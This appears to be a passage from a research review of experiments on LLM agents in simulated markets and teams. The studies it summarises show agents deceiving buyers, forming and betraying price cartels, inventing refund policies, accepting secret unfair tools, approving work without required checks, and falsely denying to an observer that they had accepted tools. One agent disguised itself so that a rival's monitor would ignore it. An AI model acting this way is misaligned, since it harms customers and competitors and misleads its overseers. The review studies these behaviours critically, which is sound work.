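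They plan to calculate three measures in addition to the collusion index. The commitment rate is the share of a seller's announcements that it carries out, so a seller that announces a tactic in eight rounds and follows it in six has a rate of 0.75. Informativeness is the mutual information between announcements and listings, which is zero when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Response is how much a seller's share of deceptive listings depends on how many other sellers announced deception in that round.

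In theory, informativeness and response should both be zero in a market where everything sells. If sellers did respond, the cause would have to be something about the model, such as a tendency to go along with a group. When warrants are available, listings should depend on the warrant, which is costly to attach to a false claim, and not on the free announcements. Lei and colleagues also plan a version with scarce demand, where sellers could gain from an agreement.

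The response measure comes closest to testing whether deception spreads, but like the collusion index, it can count separate reactions to the same event as influence. Researchers could rule this out by replacing some announcements with random ones and checking whether the other sellers react. They would also need a group of sellers whose announcements nobody receives, because offering deception as a possible announcement may itself encourage sellers to deceive.

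### Dishonesty without a seller channel

Sellers can be almost uniformly dishonest without any contact with each other. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated expert services such as medicine or legal advice, where customers do not know which treatment they need. Four experts competed for four customers, all running on GPT-5.1.

Each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both kinds. The customer gained 10 if the treatment worked and had to pay either way. Experts could undertreat a big problem, overtreat a small one, or charge for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one.

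The experts decided separately, saw only their own histories, and had no channel for communicating with each other. The table shows how often they undertreated big problems in 16-round markets. The human figures come from a laboratory experiment that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published in 2011.

| Who played the experts | Customers could not recognise experts | Customers could recognise experts |
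|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated objective | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise the joint payoff | 6% | 3% |

The four experts had no way to coordinate, but they all undertreated nearly every customer, which an outsider could mistake for the work of a cartel. They were copies of one model with the same incentives and instructions. A short change to those instructions nearly eliminated the undertreatment without adding a way to coordinate.

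The customers did little to discourage fraud, because they chose mainly by price and kept returning to dishonest experts even when they could identify them. When experts were maximising their own payoff, customers earned $55 in total over the 16 rounds if they could recognise individual experts, and $160 if they could not. They would have earned $102 by refusing all treatment.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five language models on bargaining over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. Each negotiation had one buyer and one seller, so the seller had no other seller to coordinate with. The two exchanged messages and offers for up to six rounds. The buyer had a maximum price it would pay, and the seller had a minimum it would accept.

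In some trials, the seller knew both price limits and the buyer knew only its own. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, then rated the seller's honesty about its own limit from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. The averages for the five models ranged from 1.04 to 1.25. One seller with a limit of $1.29 offered its rice at $1.95 as a "fair price".

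Misleading the buyer did not get these sellers a better deal. The uninformed buyers took 58 to 70% of the gains from trade, although game theory predicts that the better-informed side will get more. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to earn more, the agents became stronger bargainers but less honest. Still, people often bluff about their lowest price when they haggle, and a seller that does so does not mislead the buyer about the goods.

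*Do Language Models Deceive?* reports that models in simulated art auctions used deception in 44% of competitive interactions without being told to. Their tactics included feigning disinterest, and their private reasoning differed from what they said publicly. The models classified these tactics themselves, so the 44% depends on what they counted as deception. It is unclear from the abstract whether bidders could message one another, and a bidder can feign disinterest alone, so the figure is evidence of individual deception and not of bidders working together.

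### Penalties based on complaints

Warrants only work if someone can check the product after the sale. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for platforms that have only complaints to go on. In each round, it lowers a merchant's rating by

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the complaint rate, r is the merchant's current rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the severity of the penalty. Only complaints above the threshold τ count, which protects honest merchants from customers who complain by mistake. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained by mistake and τ was about 7.5%, so an honest merchant normally lost nothing. A merchant with a 20% complaint rate was penalized for the 12.5 percentage points above the threshold.

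The factor λ makes the penalty larger for highly rated merchants, because buyers scrutinise them less and so are less likely to complain when misled. Yang and colleagues calculated λ to be about 3.6, so a merchant with a perfect rating loses about 4.6 times as much as one with a rating of zero for the same excess complaints.

In markets of 30 merchants, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule and 91% under a strong flat penalty without a threshold. The combined harm to buyers and honest sellers was also lower than with no penalty or with any of five alternative rules. This was true for all four models that played the merchants.

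But the penalty alone barely changed how much merchants fabricated. It protected buyers mainly by reducing the sales of merchants with poor ratings. Merchants became more honest only when the penalty was combined with the prompt to reconsider. When they kept this lesson in memory, the share of their added claims that were false fell by 57 to 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 to 34 points for the other two.

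Just explaining in the instructions how fabrication affects ratings and sales worked much less well, and about half of the added claims were still false. But in TruthMarketTwin, a stated penalty seems to have been enough, if the sellers really never paid it. The results may differ because the models did, or because the warrant instructions gave the exact dollar loss from a successful challenge.

These merchants could not message each other. Yang and colleagues leave colluding merchants to future work, and the threshold could be vulnerable to them. A platform that does not know how often satisfied buyers complain has to estimate it from the merchants with the fewest complaints. This works as long as nearly honest merchants are the largest group. If too many merchants fabricate, the platform will mistake their complaint rate for the normal one and set the threshold too high to punish them.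 This could happen without any agreement among the merchants, but an agreement would make it easier.

### One seller behind many names

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve buyers and twelve seller accounts. Coordination was part of the design, because one dishonest party ran three, six or nine of the seller accounts. All its cars were in poor condition and worth $5,000 to a buyer, but it advertised them as being in better condition. A buyer who paid $45,000 for one advertised as "mint" would lose $40,000.

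The accounts' listings differed in style, so they did not look like copies. Each account had its own rating, based on its last ten reviews. When fewer than 30% of these were positive, the dishonest party abandoned the account and opened a new one, which started with a rating of 80%.

These are Sybil identities controlled by one party, so they had no need to exchange messages or reach an agreement. The researchers also decided in advance that this party would deceive. The experiment therefore tests how well buyers cope with a ring, not whether independent AI sellers would form one.

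Karten and colleagues tested three models as buyers, with three runs for each setting. The buyers coped fairly well. The ring collected less than 5% of the market's revenue when it held a quarter of the accounts, and 10 to 17% when it held three quarters. Honest sellers also lost business, because suspicious buyers passed on more listings. Buyers made about ten bids per round when the ring had three accounts, but only six when it had nine.

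Buyers could have used ratings to spot the ring, but they did not do so consistently. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the ring's fell to between 40 and 50%. Karten and colleagues then instructed buyers to compare each price with the normal range for the claimed quality, check it against the seller's rating, and look for patterns across listings. With Gemini 3 Flash as the buyer and half the accounts in the ring, these instructions cut the ring's share of revenue by about 30%, and buyers, who had been losing heavily, almost broke even.

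Training a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to recognise the ring raised its detection rate only from 88% to 92%. Its rate of buying from honest sellers stayed between 17% and 33%. A buyer can avoid most fraud by rejecting most listings, so a high detection rate is impressive only if the buyer still trades with honest sellers.

The ring in this market gained fresh ratings and a larger share of the listings that buyers saw. It could gain little by repeating a claim, because each account sold a different car and buyers had no reason to treat one listing as confirmation of another. The experiment therefore does not show whether AI buyers would mistake several accounts' agreement about the same product for independent evidence.

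Karten and colleagues also ran a market with honest descriptions, in which five firms set their own prices for identical goods. The firms could see some of their rivals' prices but exchanged no messages. All of them would have gained from keeping prices above cost. When each customer compared three firms, 87% of the Gemini 3 Flash firms and 67% of the GPT-5.4 firms went bankrupt because they undercut each other until they were selling at a loss. Firms running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept their prices at almost twice the cost of the goods, and none of them failed. Whether sellers can keep prices above cost without communicating therefore seems to depend heavily on the model.

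## Experiments in which AI agents make secret agreements

Researchers have run several experiments in which AI agents could make agreements at other people's expense. Most of the agreements were about prices. Some agents deceived other members of their own cartel, and in some experiments no agent made a false statement.

### Vending machines with competitors

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 commercially available models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. They worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI models on realistic business tasks. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, each agent started with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas. It had to find suppliers, negotiate wholesale prices, set its own prices and deal with complaints. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit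 but neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct. In some runs an agent worked alone, and in others four agents shared a market and could email each other.

In one shared market, three agents formed a price cartel named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It collapsed when one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war". The cartel worked against customers, but Harvard Gazette does not report that the agents told them anything false about prices. The member that undercut the agreed prices had misled its two partners, who were relying on its word.

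The agents deceived customers about refunds by claiming that defects were normal product variation or by citing company policies that did not exist. These false claims saved the agents money, but an agent can invent a refund policy alone, and nothing in the account suggests that several agents agreed on one.

Soltes says the misconduct was deliberate. The agents' reasoning logs also point to saving money as a motive for some of the refund refusals. Agents paid a fee for the text they generated, including their reasoning, so considering a refund cost them money. Some began to dismiss requests without reviewing them, which is bad service but doesn't require lying.

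Harvard Gazette gives examples of misconduct but not how often each kind occurred. Andon Labs has published some rates from other business simulations. In its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

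Andon Labs also held a competition in July 2026 between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. Once the others had agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin and could expect to take customers from both rivals. By a behavioural definition, Sol deceived the other sellers, while customers could buy from it for a cent less than the agreed minimum.

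According to Vending Times, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 did not make the highest profit, however. TechFeed reports that Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Vending Times gives Opus 5 a balance of $11,182, but TechFeed attributes that figure to separate tests in which the model had no competitors. These results come from a single round, so they are weak evidence of whether cheating on a cartel is generally profitable.

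### Auctions with a chat channel

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, tested possible causes of collusion separately. In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asking prices, and a trade goes through when the two meet. Sellers coordinated more when they could message each other directly. Their tendency to collude also varied with the model they ran on, with oversight, and with urgent demands from authority figures. This is better evidence about the effect of communication than Lei and colleagues' market, where the seller channel opened at the same time as an alarming message appeared.

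*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a less formal experiment in which three buyers and three sellers traded in an auction for eight rounds. Agents on both sides could message each other over a chat channel or stay silent, and the prompts did not suggest what to use the channel for.

Each trade took place at the midpoint between the bid and the asking price. If a buyer bids $93 and a seller asks $70, they trade at $81.50. If the seller asks $80 instead, they trade at $86.50, unless a rival takes the trade by asking less. Sellers can therefore gain by agreeing to keep their asking prices high. In many games they tried to do this by proposing minimum prices and taking turns winning the best trades.

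OpenAI's model o3 read the logs and gave each agent's conduct an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with GPT-4o at 23%, Claude Opus 4 at 36% and o3 at 51%. These figures depend on the judgement of o3 alone, which was also one of the 13 models tested. They reflect what the agents wrote more than what buyers paid. The post does not compare prices with those in games without chat, so some of the proposals may have had little effect.

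None of the messages quoted in the post is a lie to a buyer about how sellers set their prices. Some may not have been secret, since o3 described them as public appeals.

Other runs blocked messages between sellers and between buyers, and some sellers and buyers then made deals with each other. In one game, a seller running on Claude Opus 4 repeatedly agreed to ask $40 while a buyer bid $64, so that they traded at $52. The low asking price and high bid helped the pair match ahead of their competitors. Closing the seller channel evidently doesn't prevent every private deal, although the post gives only four examples from these runs and no rate. These deals are a problem because the auction relies on sealed bids and they harm competitors who aren't involved, though buyers and sellers also agree on prices in ordinary trade.

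### Price floors with and without a channel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round one agent offered "to coordinate who covers which niches", and by the third the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

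When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but firms that compete hard to sell identical goods also end up charging the same price, close to cost. Anthropic doesn't say how far above cost the agents' prices were, so it is hard to tell how much they colluded without direct communication, or how much more they colluded with it.

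One way to tell whether agents are colluding is to look at what happens when one undercuts the others. In theory, the fear of a price war keeps prices up, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) therefore tests whether agents enforce collusion, instead of relying on high prices or the agents' written reasoning. Matching prices on a listings board do not show enforcement, but the Bay Street cartel shows at least the beginnings of it, since one member treated undercutting as an act of war.

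The agents' similarity may explain some of their behaviour. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. If copies of a model can defect together because they think alike, they might also arrive at a high price for the same reason.

The clearest deception in Anthropic's experiments occurred between agents in conflict. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program in three different languages, without telling them about each other. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its version identify itself as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. Some of these conflicts, along with the deception, ended when the agents explained their goals to each other and agreed on a truce. This happened in 98%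 of runs with Claude Mythos 5.

### Dividing a market, and what a ban does

Two firms can divide a market between them without exchanging any messages. Lin and colleagues gave two language-model firms the same two goods to produce. One firm could make the first good for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. In each round, both firms chose how much of each good to make. The price of a good then depended on the total quantity Q that the two firms had made:

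P = 100 − Q/2.

Economists call this Cournot competition. If each firm chooses the best response to the other, it makes about 47 units of the good it produces cheaply and 27 of the other. Each good then sells for $63.33, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only the good it produces cheaply, it does best with 60 units, which sell for $70 each and earn it $1,800 a round. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about $356 more a round and costs buyers $6.67 more per unit.

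The firms saw past prices and quantities but could not message each other, and did not know how many rounds there would be. In all ten runs that Lin and colleagues report for these costs, the cheaper producer of each good took over nearly the whole market for it. But the firms often made too much to benefit from this, with each settling at around 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. By the formula above, a total of 85 units of a good sells for $57.50 each. Buyers therefore pay less than the competitive price even though the market looks divided, and each firm earns slightly less than it would by competing.

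*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of market to compare a written ban with enforced penalties. It tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against each other. The first condition had no rules. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion and market division. In the third, a program monitored the market and issued warnings, then fines, and in rare cases suspensions.

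The fines started at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rose to 75% and then 100%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues reason that a penalty deters collusion if its size multiplied by its probability is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. A firm that earns $1,800 by dividing the market, $356 of it extra profit, would face a first fine of $630, which would be enough if the probability of a fine were at least 0.56. At the second level, the fine would be $1,350 and the probability would only have to be 0.26.

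They rated each run from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms specialised and how much more concentrated production became than under competition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs rated 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Each column covers 90 runs. The ban made little difference on average, but its effect depended on the model. The average rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast and rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. Penalties reduced the rating for every model and every pair of models. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so the firms did not simply comply from the start.

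The penalties clearly changed the firms' behaviour, but it is less clear that buyers benefited. The program fined firms for specialisation and concentration, and the ratings measure the same two things. A split of 80 units and 5 would get the highest rating even though its price is below the competitive one. The published profit comparison does not settle the matter either. Without rules, the two firms' total profit over a run averaged $79,829, which the study reports as an excess of 26.6 times the competitive level. That figure can be reproduced only by comparing the profit for a whole run with the competitive profit for a single round, about $2,889 for both firms together.

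Firms in the penalty condition also received a notice about their status every round, while those under the ban saw the same text throughout, so some of the improvement could come from the notices rather than the fines. A condition with notices and no fines would separate the two, as the placebo prompt did in Yang and colleagues' study of merchants.

Pairing different models did not prevent market division. Without rules, mixed pairs had an average rating of about 3.2, compared with about 3.0 for pairs of the same model. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* cites a study by Keppo and colleagues that found less collusion among agents that differ, so the effect of differences between agents may depend on the market.

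The firms in these experiments made no claims to buyers or to each other, so they deceived no one. The results matter for deception mainly because they suggest that telling agents not to do something profitable may not stop them.

### Harm without any agreement

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates a market in which consumers lose out even though nobody communicates or reacts to a rival. A platform ranks the products of six sellers, who write their own descriptions and can pay for a better position. An AI shopping agent then chooses for the consumer, favouring products that are near the top of the list, have a badge, or are described in persuasive wording.

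The platform and the sellers cannot see each other's strategies. Each uses Q-learning, which means it tries different strategies and increasingly repeats those that earned it the most. Affonso measured consumers' gain, defined as a product's quality minus its price, and compared it with that in a market where the platform ranked products by quality and sellers described them plainly.

| Who learned to exploit the shopping agent | Change in consumers' gain |
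|---|---|
| Only the platform | −27.0% |
| Only the sellers | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

When both learned, consumers lost more than twice the 17.4% expected if the two effects were independent. When the platform ranked by quality, high-quality sellers had higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions, so persuasive wording steered the shopping agent towards better products. When the platform sold the top positions, low-quality sellers could buy them, and the worst seller's share of sales rose from 5.5% to 18.6%. In another test with fixed rankings, sellers' tactics harmed consumers only when the platform ignored quality altogether.

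The platform and the sellers do not cooperate, so this is not collusion in the usual sense. The descriptions mislead the shopping agent, but their keywords and flattering comparisons can be true.

The shopping agent in the simulation was a formula, and no language models took part. Affonso set the formula's biases to match published measurements of real models, and the effect disappeared when he removed the biases. The result is best read as a prediction of what could happen if real shopping agents are this biased and platforms can profit from those biases.

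### Offering agents a secret channel

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided whether agents had a private channel, but in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) let the agents choose. They offered an agent either a secret channel to one other player or strategic advice that only the agent and that player would receive. An agent that accepted had to name a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner also agreed.

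The offers came in two four-player games. In *Liar's Bar*, players lay cards face down and claim that all the cards match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses a challenge comes closer to elimination. In *Cleanup*, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Players can also freeze a neighbour for a few turns.

The standard offer explicitly described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then described the same tools neutrally, as private and exclusive, without calling them unfair or using hostile language. They also tested four newer models, the last four in this table, in *Liar's Bar*.

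| Model | Channel, "unfair" | Advice, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Advice, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A model's refusal of a tool described as "unfair" therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will refuse the same tool under another description. Wording other than "unfair" evidently mattered too. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed only the statement that the advantage was unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused both tools, while Qwen2.5-72B still refused the channel but accepted the advice 86% of the time.

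Accepting a tool did not always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted the secret advice every time, but in 97% of cases it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude always declined. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's acceptances led to a working alliance. A single model that refuses can block many agreements, at least if the others keep choosing it.

Zeng and Rudzicz studied what happened after acceptance using four small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *Liar's Bar*, the secret channel reduced the partners' rate of challenging other players from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. About 74% of their secret messages included a promise not to challenge each other. The secret advice told partners to let each other's suspected bluffs pass, so they did not have to come up with this themselves.

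The secret agreement in *Liar's Bar* comes closer to coordinated deception than price fixing does, because one player makes a false claim about its cards and its partner knowingly lets the claim stand. The game's rules allow and reward bluffing, so the other players have no reason to expect honesty, but they don't know that one player has promised not to check another's claims. In a marketplace, the equivalent would be a reviewer who has privately agreed never to expose a seller.

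In a follow-up test, after the four newer models had accepted a tool, an observer asked them whether they had done so. In 456 reports about secret tools, the models falsely denied accepting the tool 72 times, and in 65 of these cases they also chose to keep it. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported, "I did not accept the offered tool." Almost all the denials came when the observer could see the agent's report but not the record of its decision.

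Claude Sonnet 5 accounts for about 50 of the 72 denials, and it often denied accepting fair tools as well. That suggests a general reluctance to admit to using a tool rather than a specific attempt to hide collusion. The two OpenAI models denied accepting secret tools but not fair ones, and Claude Opus 5 never lied about either kind. Each agent answered only for itself. The denials concealed an agreement between two players, but the test didn't examine whether partners would agree on a false story.

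### Did the experiments invite collusion?

Critics can object that these prompts and games strongly encourage collusion. In the LessWrong auctions, the prompt told each agent to maximise profit and described the agent as "solely" an execution algorithm, while a separate system handled risk checks. An agent could reasonably infer that somebody else was responsible for keeping the trades legal. In *Liar's Bar*, lying is part of the game, and an agent that receives a secret tool from the game's designer may assume that using it is allowed.

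Some evidence supports this last point. Without the statement in the offer that the tool came from the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the secret channel fell from 100% to 52%, and that of the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 100% to zero. Both still accepted the secret advice every time.

Agents may also behave differently if they realise they are in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model sometimes rationalised misconduct on the grounds that no real people would suffer. At other times it considered what punishments the simulation might contain, and it turned down one opportunity to fix prices as "probably against the rules". A simulation can therefore make collusion look either more or less common than it would be in a real business.

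Zeng and Rudzicz tested the objection more directly by removing the instruction to maximise survival and points. The eight models with openly available weights accepted or refused exactly as before, and Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted both tools every time. GPT-4.1 still always accepted the channel, but its acceptance of the secret advice fell from 100% to 14%. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the advice and 68% for the channel. The instruction therefore explains much of the behaviour of some models but none of the behaviour of others. The rules and scoring remained in place, so the agents still had a reason to seek an advantage.

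Other conditions also count against the objection. The vending machine agents received no suggestion to collude or lie to customers. In the Cournot markets, 44% of runs ended in severe market division even under an explicit ban, which removed any implied permission. Erlei and Meub's experts were also dishonest without a stated objective, though each acted alone.

None of these conditions removes the incentive. That may be appropriate for a selling agent, because a business will usually want its agent to make money. An instruction to pursue profit is also more realistic than an unexplained offer of a secret and unfair tool. The vending study comes closest to an ordinary deployment, so the rates missing from its published account would be especially useful.

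## How dishonest practices spread through a group of agents

Experiments published in 2026 tracked how dishonest practices spread in pairs and larger groups of agents that review each other's work, write code or prove theorems. None was set in a market, but in some, researchers could edit what an agent remembered and what it saw of its teammates. This helps distinguish agents that agreed on a practice from those that copied it or independently made the same choice.

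### Approving work without checking it

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave pairs of agents a series of ten tasks, such as testing code or extracting records. After each task, the two agents exchanged messages and then accepted or rejected each other's work. The rules required each agent to read its partner's complete work log, a record of everything the partner had done with its tools, before accepting.

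The logs were always too long to send. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, they averaged 5,289 characters, while an agent could send only 200 characters per message and 1,000 per task. An agent that followed the rules therefore had to reject all work. But the pair earned 10 points for each verdict that matched whether the work was correct, and the agents got 85 to 94% of their tasks right, so rejecting everything would have missed those points on most tasks.

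*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strongly this reward favours breaking the rule. If the partner's work is correct with probability p, accepting it blindly earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p), so blind acceptance earns more whenever p is above 1/2. In the paper's runs with the model Qwen3.6-27B, p was 0.87, so accepting would earn 8.7 points on average and rejecting 1.3. An agent that followed the rule was also told, after most tasks, that its verdict was wrong.

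Across the ten models that Shi, Zhang and Yang tested, both agents accepted without the log at least once in 94% of the sequences. In 79%, this became the norm, meaning that the pair kept doing it for at least the last five tasks with at most one exception. Both agents ended up approving without the required evidence in 66% of all tasks.

An approval under this rule implies that the reviewer has read the log, but the reviewer had not. Most approvals did no direct harm because the work was usually fine, but they were nearly worthless as a check. In the runs by Luo and colleagues, Qwen approved its partner's work in 72.5% of verdicts, and 10.5% of all verdicts approved faulty work, so about one approval in seven was wrong. Approving tasks at random would have done about as well, since 13% of all the work was faulty.

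The agents did not always hide what they were doing. One of the Qwen agents accepted its partner's answer while stating in its verdict that it had not received the complete log. Anyone who read the verdict would have known that the agent had not properly checked the answer, but an operator who only counted approvals would have been misled.

### Three routes to the same practice

Rzeczpospolita describes three ways pairs came to approve each other's work. Some openly agreed in the chat to accept each other's work because the full log would not fit. In other pairs, one agent accepted first and earned the points, and its partner then lowered its own standards. In the remaining pairs, both agents concluded, without discussing it, that they should ignore the rule.

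The models differed in which route they usually took. The last column of this table comes from Luo and colleagues, who recalculated the rates on 10 of the study's 50 task sequences.

| Model | Typical route | Frequency of that route | Tasks with mutual unchecked approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Open negotiation | 90% | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Following a partner who did it first | 62.5% | 49% |
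| Claude Opus 4.6 | Parallel choice without a word | 68% | 82% |

Claude Opus 4.6 approved unchecked work almost as often as Gemini 3.7 Flash, but its agents usually did so without making an agreement. A monitor that searches the chat for deals would therefore catch most of the Gemini pairs but miss most of the Claude pairs. Two agents that each drop a rule for their own reasons haven't coordinated, even if they are copies of one model and do it at the same time. Shi, Zhang and Yang nevertheless call the behavior collusion with or without an agreement.

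Imitation is also hard to confirm, because a partner that began to accept one task after the other agent did may have been responding to its own feedback, which repeatedly marked its rejections as wrong.

### What the agents remember

When Shi, Zhang and Yang erased the agents' memory, mutual approval disappeared. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, examined the role of memory in more detail, using a shorter version of the game with only code-checking tasks. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs at the point where both agents had accepted work without the log for the second time. Each pair then continued from its saved history under several conditions. The table shows how often both agents accepted unchecked work afterwards.

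| Condition | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a 10-point fine and an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, past chat erased | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, private notes erased | 66% | 100% | 90% |
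| Reward stops, reasons for verdicts erased | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, all memory erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pairs that never had a reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs started approving unchecked work only when rewarded for it, but most continued after the reward ended, when a profit-seeking agent would have had no reason to. One DeepSeek agent noted in its private reasoning that the reward had stopped and that it should follow the protocol, then accepted the work anyway. Cahyono selected pairs that had formed the habit within ten tasks, so pairs that took longer to form it might give it up more easily.

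Erasing the agents' entire memory stopped the dishonest practice in all three models, but erasing only one part usually did not. In GPT-6 Luna, the practice depended on the chat, while DeepSeek continued as before when the chat, its notes or its earlier reasons were erased individually. An operator who cleared only the message log might therefore see no improvement.

The private notes probably matter more at the start. After each task, an agent wrote itself a reflection that it could read in later tasks. Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents had written a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that were still rejecting switched to accepting on the next task in 64% of cases after such a note, and in 11% after other notes. This is a correlation, and a note might record a change that was coming anyway. The finding is compatible with Cahyono's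 result, because an agent that first used its notes to justify accepting can later rely on its record of having accepted.

### Replacing one of the partners

Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a new copy that had no memory. If the practice spreads by example, the new agent should pick it up from its partner. With the reward stopped, the experienced agents went on accepting unchecked work in 73% (GPT-6 Luna), 99% (DeepSeek) and 56% (Gemini) of their verdicts, but the new agents rejected it every time.

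When the reward continued, the newcomers learned to accept. The partner's example seems to have had little effect for two of the models. GPT-6 Luna newcomers accepted in 40% of verdicts when paired with an experienced partner, compared with 31% for agents in fresh pairs, but the difference was not consistent across histories. DeepSeek agents accepted in 79% of verdicts in both conditions. Only Gemini newcomers accepted clearly more often with an experienced partner, in 49% of verdicts compared with 22% in fresh pairs.

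Replacing only one of two offending agents can leave an operator worse off than replacing both, because the remaining agent already accepts everything and mutual approval returns once the newcomer does too. Within five tasks, it returned in 15 of 30 GPT-6 Luna runs with one experienced agent, but in only 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. Mutual approval also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer came from a different model.

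An honest partner can restrain a dishonest agent, but not reliably. After the reward stopped, experienced GPT-6 Luna agents accepted unchecked work in 88% of verdicts beside their former partner and 73% beside a newcomer that always rejected. Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 56%, and DeepSeek's hardly changed. In another test, where the reward continued, an honest partner made no clear difference. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to follow the rule, which reduced mutual unchecked approval from 65% of tasks to 1%. When they paired a trained agent with an untrained one, the untrained agent accepted work without the log in 69% of its verdicts, close to the 72.5% beside another untrained agent. The trained agent did so in 8.5%.

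The training works by rewarding the evidence behind a verdict. A correct verdict based on the full log earns 1 point, rejecting without the log earns nothing, and accepting without it loses 1 point even if the work turns out to be correct. A reward based on outcomes would have needed a very large penalty to achieve the same. Suppose an unchecked approval earns 1 point if the work is correct and loses 1 + λ if it is faulty, while a rejection loses 1 or earns 1 in the same two cases. The average payoffs are

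accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ), reject: (1 − p) − p.

An agent does better by rejecting only if λ is greater than (4p − 2) / (1 − p), which is about 11 when p is 0.87. This threshold rises to 36 when p is 0.95, so more reliable agents are harder to deter from approving each other's work without scrutiny.

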